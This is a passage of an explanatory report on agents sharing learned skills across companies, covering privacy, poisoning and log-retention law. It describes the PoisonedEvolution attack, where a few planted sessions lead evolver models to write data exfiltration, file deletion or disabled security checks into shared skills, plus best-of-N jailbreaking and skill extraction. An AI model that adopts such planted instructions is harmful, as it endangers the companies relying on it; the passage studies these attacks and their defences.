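| French regional settings | Helps to identify the company | Columns may be separated differently elsewhere |
| Name of the tax adviser who receives the file | Reveals a business partner | Text quoting may not suit other advisers' software |

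Even if the fix worked, the regional settings and the tax adviser matter because they show where the lesson applies. At a company whose files separate columns with commas, an agent that follows the lesson will look for semicolons and miss the real problem.

A good sanitizer could keep the condition and drop the identifying detail, for example by writing "in files that separate columns with semicolons", but the model has to recognize which details matter. In the case of the missing invoices, the agent had not noticed that the two figures disagreed, so the model that wrote the edit would have had little reason to keep them.

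Keeping too much detail can also cause failures. In FederatedSkill's experiments, one client contributed a table of field names for comparing lists of shops, departments, assets and schools, the subjects that had come up so far. The server sent the table to another client, whose next task was about hardware in a data center. The table had no entry for hardware, so the agent used general names such as "removed_ids" where the task required "decommissioned_servers", and failed. A third client, which had not received the table, took the names from the task and succeeded.

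Yang and colleagues suggest that the server should check whether such a table covers the new task before sending the table. This check would work here because a reader can see which subjects the table covers. The server can't make the check when sanitizing has removed the only mention of a lesson's limits.

### Placeholders that the customer can reverse

Replacing private details with placeholders preserves more evidence than deleting them. The labels in *MemPrivacy*, such as EMAIL_1, let a reader follow who did what while the real details stay on the user's device. In tests with three memory systems, these labels reduced answer accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Labels that did not show the type of detail reduced it by 2.7 to 8.7 points, and asterisks reduced it by 8 to 42 points.

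Suppose the wholesaler sent the vendor a session with such labels. An inspector could see that the export stopped at CUSTOMER_NAME_7 and that the agent changed a setting and ran the export again. The label would hide the cause of the problem, which was the semicolon in the customer's name. The inspector could ask the wholesaler to look up the name and confirm that it contains a semicolon, but the vendor would have to trust the answer.

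The labels do not hide everything. The best detection model had a recall of 95% on ordinary conversations and 87% on a test with many more private details. Both figures include partial credit for near misses. Lin and colleagues also point out that an observer can draw conclusions from labels that appear together, or from what the agent does. A session that contains labels for a doctor, a drug and a weekly appointment reveals something about the user even if each label hides the detail it replaced.

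### Correcting lessons by merging them

Yao and colleagues' system, Federation over Text, gives the server even less to check. Each client solves its own tasks, reflects on how it did so, and writes short lessons about the techniques it used and when to apply them. The server groups related lessons and merges them into a shared library. One lesson can contribute to several entries, including some on different subjects. The clients send no scores, and the method does not require anyone to know the right answers.

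Merging can correct many honest errors. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model, correctly answered 2.5% of a set of very hard exam questions, so most of its lessons came from failed attempts. With the merged library, it answered 9.9% correctly.

In another test, a stronger model used lessons from the small model. Its success rate on new tasks fell from 85% to 69% with the unmerged lessons, but rose to 87% with the merged library.

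Yao and colleagues give the example of a lesson on searching a collection of emails. The advice was to choose emails by file name, which works only if the names describe the contents. The lesson came from an agent that had scored zero on its task. In the merged library, the advice was instead to use file names only to narrow the search, and then to read the emails. The server could make this correction because the weakness was visible in the lesson's text and other lessons covered the missing steps. It could not have found the 106 missing invoices this way. These tests also involved mistakes rather than planted advice.

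The attack found no personal details in the system's lessons, but one lesson made it possible to infer that the task involved a file called "ai blog.txt". Yao and colleagues state that their tests do not establish a general privacy guarantee.

### Letting other customers test a lesson

A server can rely less on the sender's score if it asks other clients to try the lesson, as in *FedSkillGit* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026). Each client sanitizes its edit and checks it against a list of private values from its own data. The server merges the edits into a candidate skill and sends it to the clients, which test it on their own private tasks and return only their success rates. The server publishes the candidate if the combined result is at least as good as the current version's.

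In the invoice case, companies whose files use commas could report that the semicolon lesson doesn't help them, without disclosing any sessions. An exception for one named supplier would still pass if no other company's test tasks included that supplier's invoices. A malicious client could also report false success rates.

*Federated Agent Optimization*, the framework by a different group, Yang, Kou and colleagues, includes a stricter test in which each client decides for itself. A client adds a lesson only if its measured success rate rises by at least 2e, where

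e = √( ((m + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/η)) / (2n) ).

n is the number of test tasks, m is the number of lessons the client is considering, and η is the risk it accepts of ending up worse off than without the shared lessons. For one lesson, a risk of 5% and 100 test tasks, e is about 0.15, so the lesson has to raise the success rate by 30 percentage points. To accept a lesson that raises it by 5 points, a client would need about 3,500 test tasks. Few of the vendor's 30 customers would have that many for invoice exports. FedSkillGit's rule is easier to meet, but it is also more likely to let a harmful skill pass by luck.

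### Counting the cases behind a lesson

The same framework is the source of the support threshold discussed under differential privacy, which lets sender j share a lesson z only if

|{e ∈ D_j : e ⊨ z}| ≥ n_min,

where D_j is the sender's private data and e ⊨ z means that case e shows the pattern described in the lesson. The sender does the counting, so an attacker need not even stage the cases and can simply lie about their number.

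The rule also has gaps even when the sender is honest. It counts cases that support a lesson but not cases that contradict it. If quoting text fixed five exports but not twenty others, the lesson would still meet a threshold of five. Five attempts at the same broken export might also count as five cases, depending on how the sender defines a case.

The vendor would learn more if the sender reported that the fix had worked in 5 of 25 cases, involving three separate incidents. Those numbers reveal little about the company, but the vendor couldn't verify them. In Zhu and colleagues' system, the models that write and review lessons have the full sessions, so they can compare successes with failures directly and work out when the advice applies.

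### When the rule itself is the secret

Sanitizing a lesson protects it only if the confidential part is a detail that the client can remove. Yang, Kou and colleagues note that an abstract business rule can itself be a trade secret. In one of their examples, banks might share the lesson that three failed one-time codes lock an account for 30 minutes. This rule names no customer or bank, but it might help a fraudster.

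The wholesaler's agent might learn a rule such as "when a customer threatens to leave, offer free delivery before offering a discount". A filter for names and numbers would find nothing to remove, yet a competitor could use the rule in its next negotiation. FederatedSkill's audit would probably miss this kind of leak because it searched for individual sensitive items, not for procedures, which the system is designed to share.

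A company can reveal a procedure without ever sharing the skill file. *Agent Skills Matter* (2026) presents a method that gives an agent harmless-looking tasks, compares its visible steps with those of an agent without the skill, and infers the skill's instructions from the differences. Agents that used the inferred instructions scored 6.9 points higher on average than agents with no skill.

Because edits in FederatedSkill are readable, someone at the wholesaler could review each one before it leaves the company. A manager would recognize the delivery offer as confidential and could open the exported file to check whether it contained all 1,310 invoices.

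## SkillClaw: pooled sessions, poisoned skills and a check on who contributed

A reviewer at the wholesaler can check a lesson only against the wholesaler's own sessions. To compare it with what happened at the other 29 companies, someone has to collect all the sessions in one place. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which users' agents upload their sessions to shared storage and a server turns them into skills for everyone. The developers work at Amap, Alibaba's mapping business, and have released the software as open source. It works with OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, and with several coding agents.

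### From everyday sessions to a shared skill

A program on each user's computer sits between the agent and its language model. It records the user's request, every tool call and its result, any errors, the user's reactions and the final answer. Ma and colleagues collect all this because most faults in skills are procedural. For example, a wrongly formatted argument in a tool call can make a task fail without leaving a trace in the final answer.

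The server shortens each session to a list of steps, with long values cut to about 400 characters, and adds a summary of 8 to 15 sentences. It then groups the sessions by the skills the agents used. If a skill for invoice exports worked at twenty companies and failed at three, comparing the sessions may show what the three have in common.

A model called the evolver reads each group along with the current skill. It can edit the skill, write a new one or leave everything as it is. Its instructions are to keep whatever the successful sessions support, change only what the failures call for, and do nothing if the evidence is weak. The server then sends the result to all agents.

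Pooling sessions gives the server evidence that it would not receive if customers shared only edits, as they do in FederatedSkill. With the incomplete export, the evolver could notice that the file held 1,204 invoices instead of 1,310, as long as neither figure was cut when the session was shortened.

### Six days with eight simulated users

SkillClaw tests each new version of a skill before users get it. At night, the system runs the old and new versions on that day's tasks, using the idle environments of users' agents. A model compares the outcomes, and the new version replaces the old one only if it does better.

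Ma and colleagues simulated eight users for six days on WildClawBench, a set of long tasks such as summarizing workplace messages or finding research papers. They reported results for four of its six categories. Scores rose in all four, but not always after a skill had changed:

| Category | Day 1 | Day 6 | Points gained after a new skill | Points gained with no new skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.0% | 60.3% | 6.3 | 0 |
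| Search and retrieval | 22.7% | 34.6% | 7.3 | 4.6 |
| Creative work | 11.6% | 21.8% | 10.2 | 0 |
| Safety | 24.0% | 32.0% | 0 | 8.0 |

The last column covers nights when the system retested its existing skills and recorded a higher score. Those gains may be chance variation, although skills accepted on earlier nights could have contributed to the safety result. The scores never fall, and the social interaction score is 60.34% for five days in a row, which suggests that the system carried its best score forward instead of measuring again each day.

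The experiment did not compare eight users who pool their sessions with eight who learn separately, so it can't show how much users gain in return for giving up their sessions.

### Optional checks and missing privacy rules

According to AMAP-ML's *SkillClaw* documentation, the server by default publishes new skills directly, without the nightly test. An operator can instead have users' idle machines evaluate each candidate first, but the example settings require only one approval, so an attacker whose machine happened to do the evaluation could approve a planted skill.

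Alibaba Cloud's *SkillClaw × Nacos* describes a stricter arrangement, in which each new skill goes to a registry as a draft and needs a review before release. The registry can scan skills for sensitive information and dangerous commands.

Neither the paper nor the documentation discusses the privacy of the sessions. The registry's scan doesn't address it either, because it examines only finished skills, and by then the sessions are already in shared storage. *P-FedSkill* describes sharing raw sessions as impractical in real deployments for this reason.

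The software's dashboard displays the shared sessions behind each skill, so group members can probably read one another's sessions unless the operator restricts access to the storage. The nightly test reuses tasks from the day's sessions, and the paper does not say whether one user's task can run in another user's environment.

The skills themselves can reveal how a company's systems work. The evolver's instructions treat service addresses, port numbers and file paths as the most valuable part of a skill. In a small test, the score for saving a report rose from 28% to 100% once the skill covered details such as where to save the file and in what format. Such details are useful within one company, but if 30 companies pooled their skills, each could learn how the others have set up their internal systems. Sanitizing the skills would remove some of the details that make them work.

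### Three planted sessions in a batch of thirty

In *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a user could change a shared skill just by contributing sessions. Their attacker can read the current skill but can't edit it directly, and can't see other users' sessions or the evolver's instructions. They call the attack PoisonedEvolution.

The tests used a spreadsheet skill and four kinds of unwanted behavior. Chen and colleagues replaced anything dangerous with an inert stand-in, such as a dummy web address. A trial counted as a successful attack if the evolver added the behavior to the skill's text. No agent carried out any of the behaviors.

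Chen and colleagues tested six models as evolvers, running 100 trials on each with 3 planted sessions in every batch of 30. The behavior entered the skill in 546 of the 600 trials, or 91%. GPT-5.4 wrote it into the skill least often, in 70 trials, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and one of the two Qwen models did so in all 100. In a separate set of 600 trials, with four models and no existing skill to edit, the behavior entered the new skill 490 times.

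SkillClaw has two optional checks, one that rates the quality of sessions and one that tests a skill before publication. Both were off in these trials, so the results apply to the software's default way of publishing. The checks might have stopped some of the planted behaviors, but neither covers who sent the sessions, and a test of task performance can miss a behavior that doesn't interfere with the task. In one comparison on 100 spreadsheet tasks, an agent with a poisoned skill fully solved 20%, compared with 18% for an agent without any skill.

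The number of planted sessions made a large difference:

| Planted sessions | Batch size | Planted share | Trials in which the behavior entered the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3.3% | 5 of 25 |
| 2 | 30 | 6.7% | 21 of 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 10% | 25 of 25 |
| 3 | 100 | 3% | 22 of 25 |
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 0 of 5 |

The attack succeeded 20% of the time with one poisoned session in 30 and 88% of the time with three in 100, although the shares are almost the same. The number of repetitions seems to matter much more than the share. In federated averaging, a larger group shrinks the effect of three malicious updates of limited size. Here, 70 additional honest sessions gave little protection, probably because they did not contradict the planted behavior.

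### Why repetition looks like experience

A system that learns from sessions has to ignore steps that merely coincided with success. If one agent restarts a program before an export and the export works, the restart may have had nothing to do with it. The step looks more useful if several agents do the same and succeed.

This reasoning is sound when the sessions are independent. Suppose a pointless step appears by accident in one of every 50 sessions. The chance that it appears by accident in three given sessions from unrelated companies is (1/50)³, or one in 125,000, so if it does appear in all three, there is probably a reason for it. The calculation fails if one person wrote all three sessions, because that person can repeat the step at will.

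Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, expresses the difference in terms of information. Let Θ be the fact in question, such as whether a fix works, let R be the reports already counted, and let Z be a new report. The new report adds nothing if

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0,

where I is the information that Z provides about Θ to someone who already has R. Bara calls such a report an epistemic Sybil, after Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many.

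Honest reports can mislead in the same way when they are repeated. Bara had language models write reports on invented documents and combined the reports as if they were independent. With one report, the range of estimates contained the true value 94% of the time. With 32 reports on the same document, the range became far too narrow and contained the true value only 26% of the time.

### Trace2Skill: a weaker effect with separate analysis

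Chen and colleagues repeated the attack on *Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a system from Alibaba's Qwen team that examines sessions one at a time before combining them. It learns from an agent's attempts at a set of training tasks. One model proposes edits to the skill based on successful sessions. Another analyzes the failures, and can open the files involved and test a possible fix before proposing it. It drops failures it can't explain. The system then merges all the proposals into a single edit, in several rounds if necessary.

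On one set of spreadsheet tasks, this raised the success rate of a human-written skill from 48% to 70%. In other tests, results ranged from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 58.

The merging step favors edits that appear in many proposals and discards those that appear only once. Ni and colleagues justify this on the grounds that each proposal comes from a different session. This reasoning is enough when the operator runs all the sessions, but in a shared pool one person can contribute several sessions.

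Again with 3 planted sessions in batches of 30, the behavior entered the skill in 369 of 600 trials, or 61.5%:

| Planted behavior | SkillClaw | Trace2Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Send data to an outside address | 137 of 150 | 101 of 150 |
| Delete source files | 139 of 150 | 124 of 150 |
| Install software from another source | 124 of 150 | 116 of 150 |
| Turn off security checks | 146 of 150 | 28 of 150 |
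| All | 546 of 600 | 369 of 600 |

Turning off security checks entered SkillClaw's skills more often than any other behavior, but it entered Trace2Skill's least often. Chen and colleagues think this is because the Trace2Skill trials used failed sessions, and the model that studies failures looks for missing abilities, which a relaxed safety rule doesn't resemble. A filter built around the behaviors that get into one system's skills could therefore miss those that get into another's.

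### From a poisoned skill to actual harm

A planted instruction does harm only if an agent later loads the skill and follows it. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, measured these two steps separately. They tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods, including SkillClaw, on a mix of harmful and ordinary tasks. They then erased everything except the skills and gave each agent new, harmless tasks.

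All 21 combinations had written unsafe skills. In 19 of them, an agent loaded such a skill during the new tasks, and in 15 it caused harm. With SkillClaw on OpenClaw, harm occurred in 1.3% of the new tasks, the same as with no learning at all. Each agent learned only from its own sessions, so the study did not test pooling. It does show that the 91% for PoisonedEvolution, which measures how often the text of a skill changed, can't be used to estimate how often harm would follow.

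Mao and colleagues also built a defense that does not depend on who contributed. One model looks for unsafe passages in each new skill, another cuts or narrows them, and the system later retires skills that lead to harm. With two other learning methods on OpenClaw, the defense reduced the harm rate in the new tasks from 21.3% to 4.0%. Agents also completed fewer of those tasks, down from 53.3% to 40.7%. A gentler version had a harm rate of 5.3% and a completion rate of 52.0%.

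### Requiring separate sources

Chen and colleagues propose checking where a pattern comes from before it enters a skill. In their pilot, a pattern needs support from at least three users and three clusters (groups of accounts or sessions that appear to share an origin). No source may supply a majority of the sessions, and heavily overlapping text counts against the pattern.

The accounting vendor could apply this check by treating each company as one cluster:

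| Invented case | Users | Clusters | Largest share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster stages three sessions with one login | 1 | 1 | 100% | Rejected |
| A fraudster uses three logins at one company | 3 | 1 | 100% | Rejected |
| Three companies report the semicolon fix in 2, 2 and 1 sessions | 3 | 3 | 40% | Accepted |
| Three companies report it in 8, 1 and 1 sessions | 3 | 3 | 80% | Rejected |
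| Only the wholesaler has found a correct fix | 1 | 1 | 100% | Rejected |
| Three companies collude and word their sessions differently | 3 | 3 | 33% | Accepted |

The vendor could correct the fourth result by counting each company once. The fifth result is harder to avoid, as it also was with the threshold under differential privacy.

In the pilot, the check reduced the attacker's success from 25 of 25 trials to 0 of 25. This was almost inevitable, because all the planted sessions in a trial belonged to one cluster and the check requires three. Chen and colleagues took the grouping as given, so the pilot does not show whether an operator could work out which sessions belong together. The check also accepted the one harmless pattern they tried, which was supported by five varied sessions, but one case is too few to estimate how often it would reject good lessons.

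They describe the results as preliminary and warn that coordinated fake accounts could imitate diversity. The minimum cluster size in Anthropic Insights has the same weakness. To fake three sources in the vendor's pool, an attacker would need access to three companies. In SkillClaw, users choose their own alias in a settings file, so one person could easily appear as three unless the operator verifies accounts.

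Comparing texts may not reveal the deception. In one of Bara's experiments, a program grouped reports by similarity to estimate how many sources they had. Changing how the reports presented their content shifted the estimate by 1.4 groups on average, while quadrupling the true number of sources shifted it by 0.04. Bara proves that no method can always distinguish copies from independent agreement using the reports alone.

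An operator that does know which sessions share a source could discount them rather than set a fixed minimum. One formula that Bara analyzes gives m related reports the weight of

m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. At ρ = 0.8, three sessions from one company count as 1.15 and thirty count as 1.24. However many sessions the company sends, the total stays below 1/ρ, or 1.25. For an attacker who invents every session, the right value of ρ is 1, and all the sessions together count as one.

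Once a planted lesson gets through, honest companies' agents that follow it also produce sessions that seem to confirm it. Chen and colleagues stopped after one round of learning and did not measure this effect. SkillClaw records which skills an agent used in each session, so an operator could leave sessions that followed the lesson out of the count.

### The data the check depends on

The check needs a stable identity for each contributor, a link from each lesson to the sessions behind it, and the text of those sessions. Common privacy measures remove much of this:

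| What the check needs | Secure aggregation | Sanitizing | Deleting sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable identities | Remain, but without a link to any lesson | Removed, unless pseudonyms replace them | Remain if stored separately |
| Links from lessons to sessions | Removed | Remain if session numbers do | Removed, or lead to nothing |
| Session text for comparison | Removed | Altered | Removed |

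With secure aggregation, the vendor could still do part of the check for lessons on a fixed list by counting how many companies confirm each one. But it could not look for copied text or find out afterwards which companies had confirmed a lesson.

After sanitizing, the vendor would need a pseudonym for each company that stays the same across sessions. This hides the company's name but lets the vendor link all of its sessions, which may be enough to identify it. Sanitizing also distorts text comparisons. Placeholders for customer names and file names make honest sessions from different companies look more alike. If a model rewrites the sessions instead, it may hide that several came from the same template.

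A vendor that deletes sessions could run the check before deleting them and store the result. Suppose it discovers two months later that two of the three supporting accounts belonged to one person. It could recount the sources if it had kept the pseudonyms and links, but it could no longer search the sessions for other signs of fraud.

SkillClaw keeps the sessions, but the session files described in the paper contain only a session number and a task number, with no field for the contributor. The evolver notes which sessions led to each edit, though in one of the server's two modes these notes don't automatically carry over to the next round. Alibaba Cloud lists tracing every skill version to its sessions as future work. A signature on the finished skill would not supply the missing information, because the operator's own server wrote the poisoned version and the signature would be valid.

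Chen and colleagues want operators to keep the sessions that support a pattern, the sessions that contradict it, the contributor clusters, the evolver version and the exact edit. For the semicolon lesson, these records would include sessions from companies where quoting text did not help, even though the skill contains nothing from those sessions.

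## Promises, laws and court orders on keeping session logs

Chen and colleagues want operators to keep the sessions behind every lesson, but the companies that sell AI models promise business customers that they will delete those same sessions. If the accounting vendor's support agents run on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, the wholesaler, the vendor and the model company all handle each session. Contracts, privacy law and court orders determine how long each may or must keep it.

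### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

Anthropic and OpenAI both promise not to train on business data unless the customer agrees. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bars the company from training models on what customers submit or the answers they receive. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* also covers "improving" its models, not only "training" them. Its promise applies by default to OpenAI's business products and its API, through which other companies' software uses its models.

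According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company deletes API sessions within 30 days unless the customer uses a service that stores them longer, the two have agreed on a different period, or Anthropic needs to keep them to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law. OpenAI keeps its abuse-detection logs, which can contain the full text of prompts and answers, for up to 30 days, with similar exceptions.

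Some customers get zero data retention, which means the model company stores no prompts or answers after it sends the reply. Anthropic and OpenAI decide case by case who qualifies, and both still keep some data from these customers. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that check sessions for misuse. If they flag a session, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse because it has to report them.

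Zero retention also suits single questions better than agents, which often need stored files and a record of earlier steps. Anthropic's hosted agent service keeps session transcripts until the customer deletes them, and its feature for storing skills is not eligible for zero retention. A vendor that wants both zero retention and a lesson pool could store the lessons on its own servers and add the relevant ones to each prompt.

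### Retention as a condition for the strongest models

For a few months in 2026, many of Anthropic's customers had to give up zero retention to use its best models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a policy, in effect from June 9, of keeping sessions with its most capable models for 30 days. Anthropic says it does this because some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Each looks like an isolated failure unless someone can compare them. The operator of a lesson pool needs stored sessions for much the same reason.

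Under the June policy, Anthropic's staff could read a stored session only through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Many customers still objected. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its own employees' use of the models and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them.

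OpenAI responded to the same problem on August 19 with *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which previews a system called Private Safety Processing. The customer stores the sessions, automated programs look for patterns across them, and OpenAI learns only the type and severity of a suspected problem. Two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar system in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The sessions can stay in the customer's own cloud account, and warnings go to the customer's staff. Eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention until the new system was ready.

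| Arrangement | Where the text of a session stays | Main exception or condition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, standard API | OpenAI, up to 30 days | Longer if needed by law or to prevent harm |
| OpenAI, zero retention | Nowhere after the reply | Images of suspected child abuse |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer's storage | Customer must set up the storage |
| OpenAI, "Private Retention" | OpenAI, encrypted | No human review unless the law requires it |
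| Anthropic, standard API | Anthropic, up to 30 days | Longer for policy enforcement or law |
| Anthropic, older form of zero retention | Nowhere after the reply | Flagged sessions, up to two years |
| Anthropic, strongest models | Anthropic or the cloud company, 30 days | Longer if flagged or required by law |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's cloud account, if it chooses | Eligible customers only |

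By default, Anthropic still keeps session logs for its strongest models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but eligible customers can avoid this. OpenAI has no such general rule, but it reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for particular customers and models after written notice. Under one version of this withdrawal, its staff may read sessions that its classifiers flag.

The new systems change who holds the log more than whether a log exists. A bank that used to leave no record with any outside party now has to store one itself so that automated monitoring can work. This could help an inspector of lessons, because the sessions still exist and the customer can open them. However, the monitoring looks for problems such as cyberattacks and stolen passwords. It might notice a fraudster using a clerk's stolen login, but neither company describes it as a check on whether a lesson is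 true.

### Whether a pooled lesson is a forbidden use

If OpenAI or Anthropic itself wanted to turn the wholesaler's session into a lesson for agents everywhere, it would not have to train a model, so a ban that covers only training would not prevent this.

OpenAI's contract has a broader ban. The May 2025 version of its services agreement lets OpenAI use customers' content to provide them with the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse, but not "to develop or improve the Services" without explicit agreement. A lesson that helps agents fix other companies' exports improves the service, so deriving it would very probably break this rule. A lesson about recognizing a fraud scheme might fall under the exception for preventing abuse.

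Anthropic's ban mentions only training, but its confidentiality clause probably also rules out reusing a session to help someone else. Customers' content counts as their confidential information, and Anthropic may use it only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the contract. Fixing the wholesaler's export is part of the service to the vendor that pays for it, but using the same session to help with a stranger's export falls outside that service, and the contract gives Anthropic no separate right to do so.

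Sanitizing would not solve this problem, because both contracts restrict the use of the content as well as its disclosure, and a model has to read the session to write even the most general lesson. Where California's privacy law applies, the data processing terms that took effect in January 2026 (OpenAI, 2025) also bar OpenAI from combining one customer's personal data with data it receives from others, unless the customer directs it to or the law permits it. Merging sessions from 30 companies could easily combine data in this way.

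If the accounting vendor runs the pool instead, it is the customer in the contract with the model company and owns the answers its agents produce. When the vendor instructs the model to write a lesson from a session, the model company is only providing the service. The vendor may not use the results to build a competing AI model, but using them for advice about invoice exports is very unlikely to count as that.

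Whether the vendor can use the wholesaler's sessions for pooled lessons then depends on the contract between them. Both model companies require the vendor to have all the rights it needs to submit the data. If the wholesaler allowed its data to be used only for its own support, the vendor would need further permission before using it for the other 29 companies. Under an older version of Anthropic's terms, customers could turn on a setting that allowed Anthropic to use their data for its products and for training. A similar setting for lessons would let the wholesaler decide before its sessions enter the pool. The vendor would still have to explain what happens to existing lessons if the wholesaler later turns the setting off.

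### The New York Times v. OpenAI

A contract can limit what a company chooses to do with a log, but a court can still demand the log. The Anthropic and OpenAI contracts both allow disclosure when the law requires it, usually with notice to the customer. A copyright case in New York showed how broad such demands can be.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, accusing them of using its articles without permission to train models that could reproduce them. Other publishers brought similar cases, and the federal court in Manhattan combined them. The publishers wanted to see how often ChatGPT repeated their articles in real conversations. They also worried that people who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would be especially likely to delete the evidence.

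On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even when a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI, which normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users who had no part in the dispute. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

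According to OpenAI, the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as API customers without zero retention. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero retention. If the accounting vendor had used the standard API that summer, OpenAI would have kept the wholesaler's sessions beyond the promised 30 days, even though neither company had any connection to newspapers. Zero retention protected sessions much better because OpenAI had no stored text to preserve.

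The obligation to preserve new logs ended on September 26, 2025, after the two sides reached an agreement that Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside and to keep preserving logs from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

The second dispute concerned chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary course of business. The publishers asked for a sample of 120 million conversations, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, drawn from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the chats that seemed relevant. It argued that nearly all of the 20 million had nothing to do with the case.

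On November 7, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample after removing identifying details. Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. Chats that contained no newspaper text could still matter, because OpenAI's defense depended partly on what people use ChatGPT for. The judges found users sufficiently protected because the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of stored chats, identifying details would be removed, and a court order limited who could see the material. When Stein ruled, the court had not yet decided the main question in the case, whether OpenAI's use of the articles was lawful.

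The people in the sample had asked for help with homework, illnesses or letters, and OpenAI had stored the chats to run its service. Neither purpose had anything to do with copyright. OpenAI could remove names from the chats but not every detail a reader might recognize, because removing the content would have made the chats useless as evidence.

### What a court could demand from a lesson pool

Suppose the planted exception for Lyon Freight got into the accounting vendor's pool, and a company that followed it paid a fraudster. If that company sued the vendor in the United States, it could ask for the lesson, the audit log and the sessions behind the lesson. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, each side can demand material that is relevant and proportionate to the needs of the case. The wholesaler's sessions could be relevant if its agent had used the same lesson, even though the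 wholesaler was not part of the lawsuit.

The vendor could not delete the sessions once it expected a lawsuit, because a party that fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence can face penalties. Deleting sessions on a regular schedule before any dispute arises is much safer, but it also removes evidence that could show the vendor had acted carefully.

Moving the sessions to the wholesaler's own storage would change who receives the demand. A court can order a company to produce documents that it controls, even if another company stores them, and American courts often treat a contractual right to obtain documents as control. If the vendor kept the right to fetch sessions to inspect lessons, it might also have to fetch them for an opponent in a lawsuit. If the vendor had no such right, the opponent could still subpoena the wholesaler.

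An audit log with no session text would reveal less, but it could still show which companies had contributed to a lesson and when, and that information might itself be confidential.

### What European privacy law allows operators to keep

European law, by contrast, requires a company to have a reason for still holding the data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the clerk's conversation with the agent, but not the wholesaler's margins as such. Usually, the wholesaler is the controller, which decides why and how to use the data. The vendor is a processor acting on the wholesaler's behalf, and the model company is a processor working for the vendor.

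Under Article 28(3)(a), a processor may use personal data only on the controller's documented instructions. If the vendor decides on its own to use the clerk's sessions for a shared pool, it counts as a controller for that use under Article 28(10). It needs its own legal basis under Article 6, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the clerk's interests. The new purpose must also be compatible with the original one, unless the clerk consents or a law provides for it. Sanitizing a session is also a use of personal data, so the vendor can't avoid these rules by promising to remove the names first.

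Three principles in Article 5 limit what a company may log and how long it may keep the data. Purpose limitation, in Article 5(1)(b), requires the company to collect data for specified purposes and bars later uses incompatible with them. Data minimization, in Article 5(1)(c), restricts it to the data necessary for those purposes. Article 5(1)(e) limits storage in identifiable form to the time those purposes require, but doesn't set a number of days.

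Inspection can be a legitimate purpose for keeping session logs. If the vendor could show that it usually discovers planted lessons within two months, it would have a reason to keep the relevant sessions for about that long. It would have a much weaker case for keeping every session forever because one might someday explain a fault. It might also keep the steps and error messages longer than the clerk's name.

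Article 17 gives the clerk a right to erasure, for instance when the data are no longer necessary or when the clerk successfully objects to their use. The right has several exceptions, listed in Article 17(3):

| Exception | What it could mean for a lesson pool |
|---|---|
| Legal obligation, (b) | A European or national law requires the vendor to keep the log |
| Research or statistics, (d) | Erasure would seriously impair a study with suitable safeguards |
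| Legal claims, (e) | The vendor needs the session to bring or defend a lawsuit |

No exception covers inspection in general, so the vendor would have to argue that it still needs the session to check a lesson in use or to deal with a legal claim. The exception for legal obligations covers only those under European and national law, so an American court order does not qualify by itself. Article 48 also restricts transfers of personal data based only on a foreign court's order. A company that operates in both Europe and the United States can therefore face an order to preserve a chat and a request to erase it at the same time, and would probably rely on the exception for legal claims.

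If the clerk's personal data had already reached the other 29 companies in a lesson, Article 19 would require the controller to tell them about the erasure, unless that was impossible or took disproportionate effort. An operator can't find the copies without a record of who received the lesson, so provenance helps with privacy as well as inspection.

### Logging under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to keep logs only for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically over their lifetime, so that people can trace when a system may become dangerous or has changed substantially. The developer must keep the logs under its control for at least six months (Article 19), and so must the organization that uses the system (Article 26(6)). Other European or national law, particularly on data protection, can override both retention requirements.

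These duties were due to take effect on August 2, 2026. Amendments adopted that year postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. As of December 2026, the six-month rule does not yet apply to anyone.

The accounting vendor's support agent would probably never fall under it, because Annex III covers uses such as sorting job applications, grading students and judging creditworthiness, not repairing an invoice export. If the vendor added an agent that assessed the credit of self-employed customers, it could be high-risk. An agent that only looked for financial fraud would fall under an exception.

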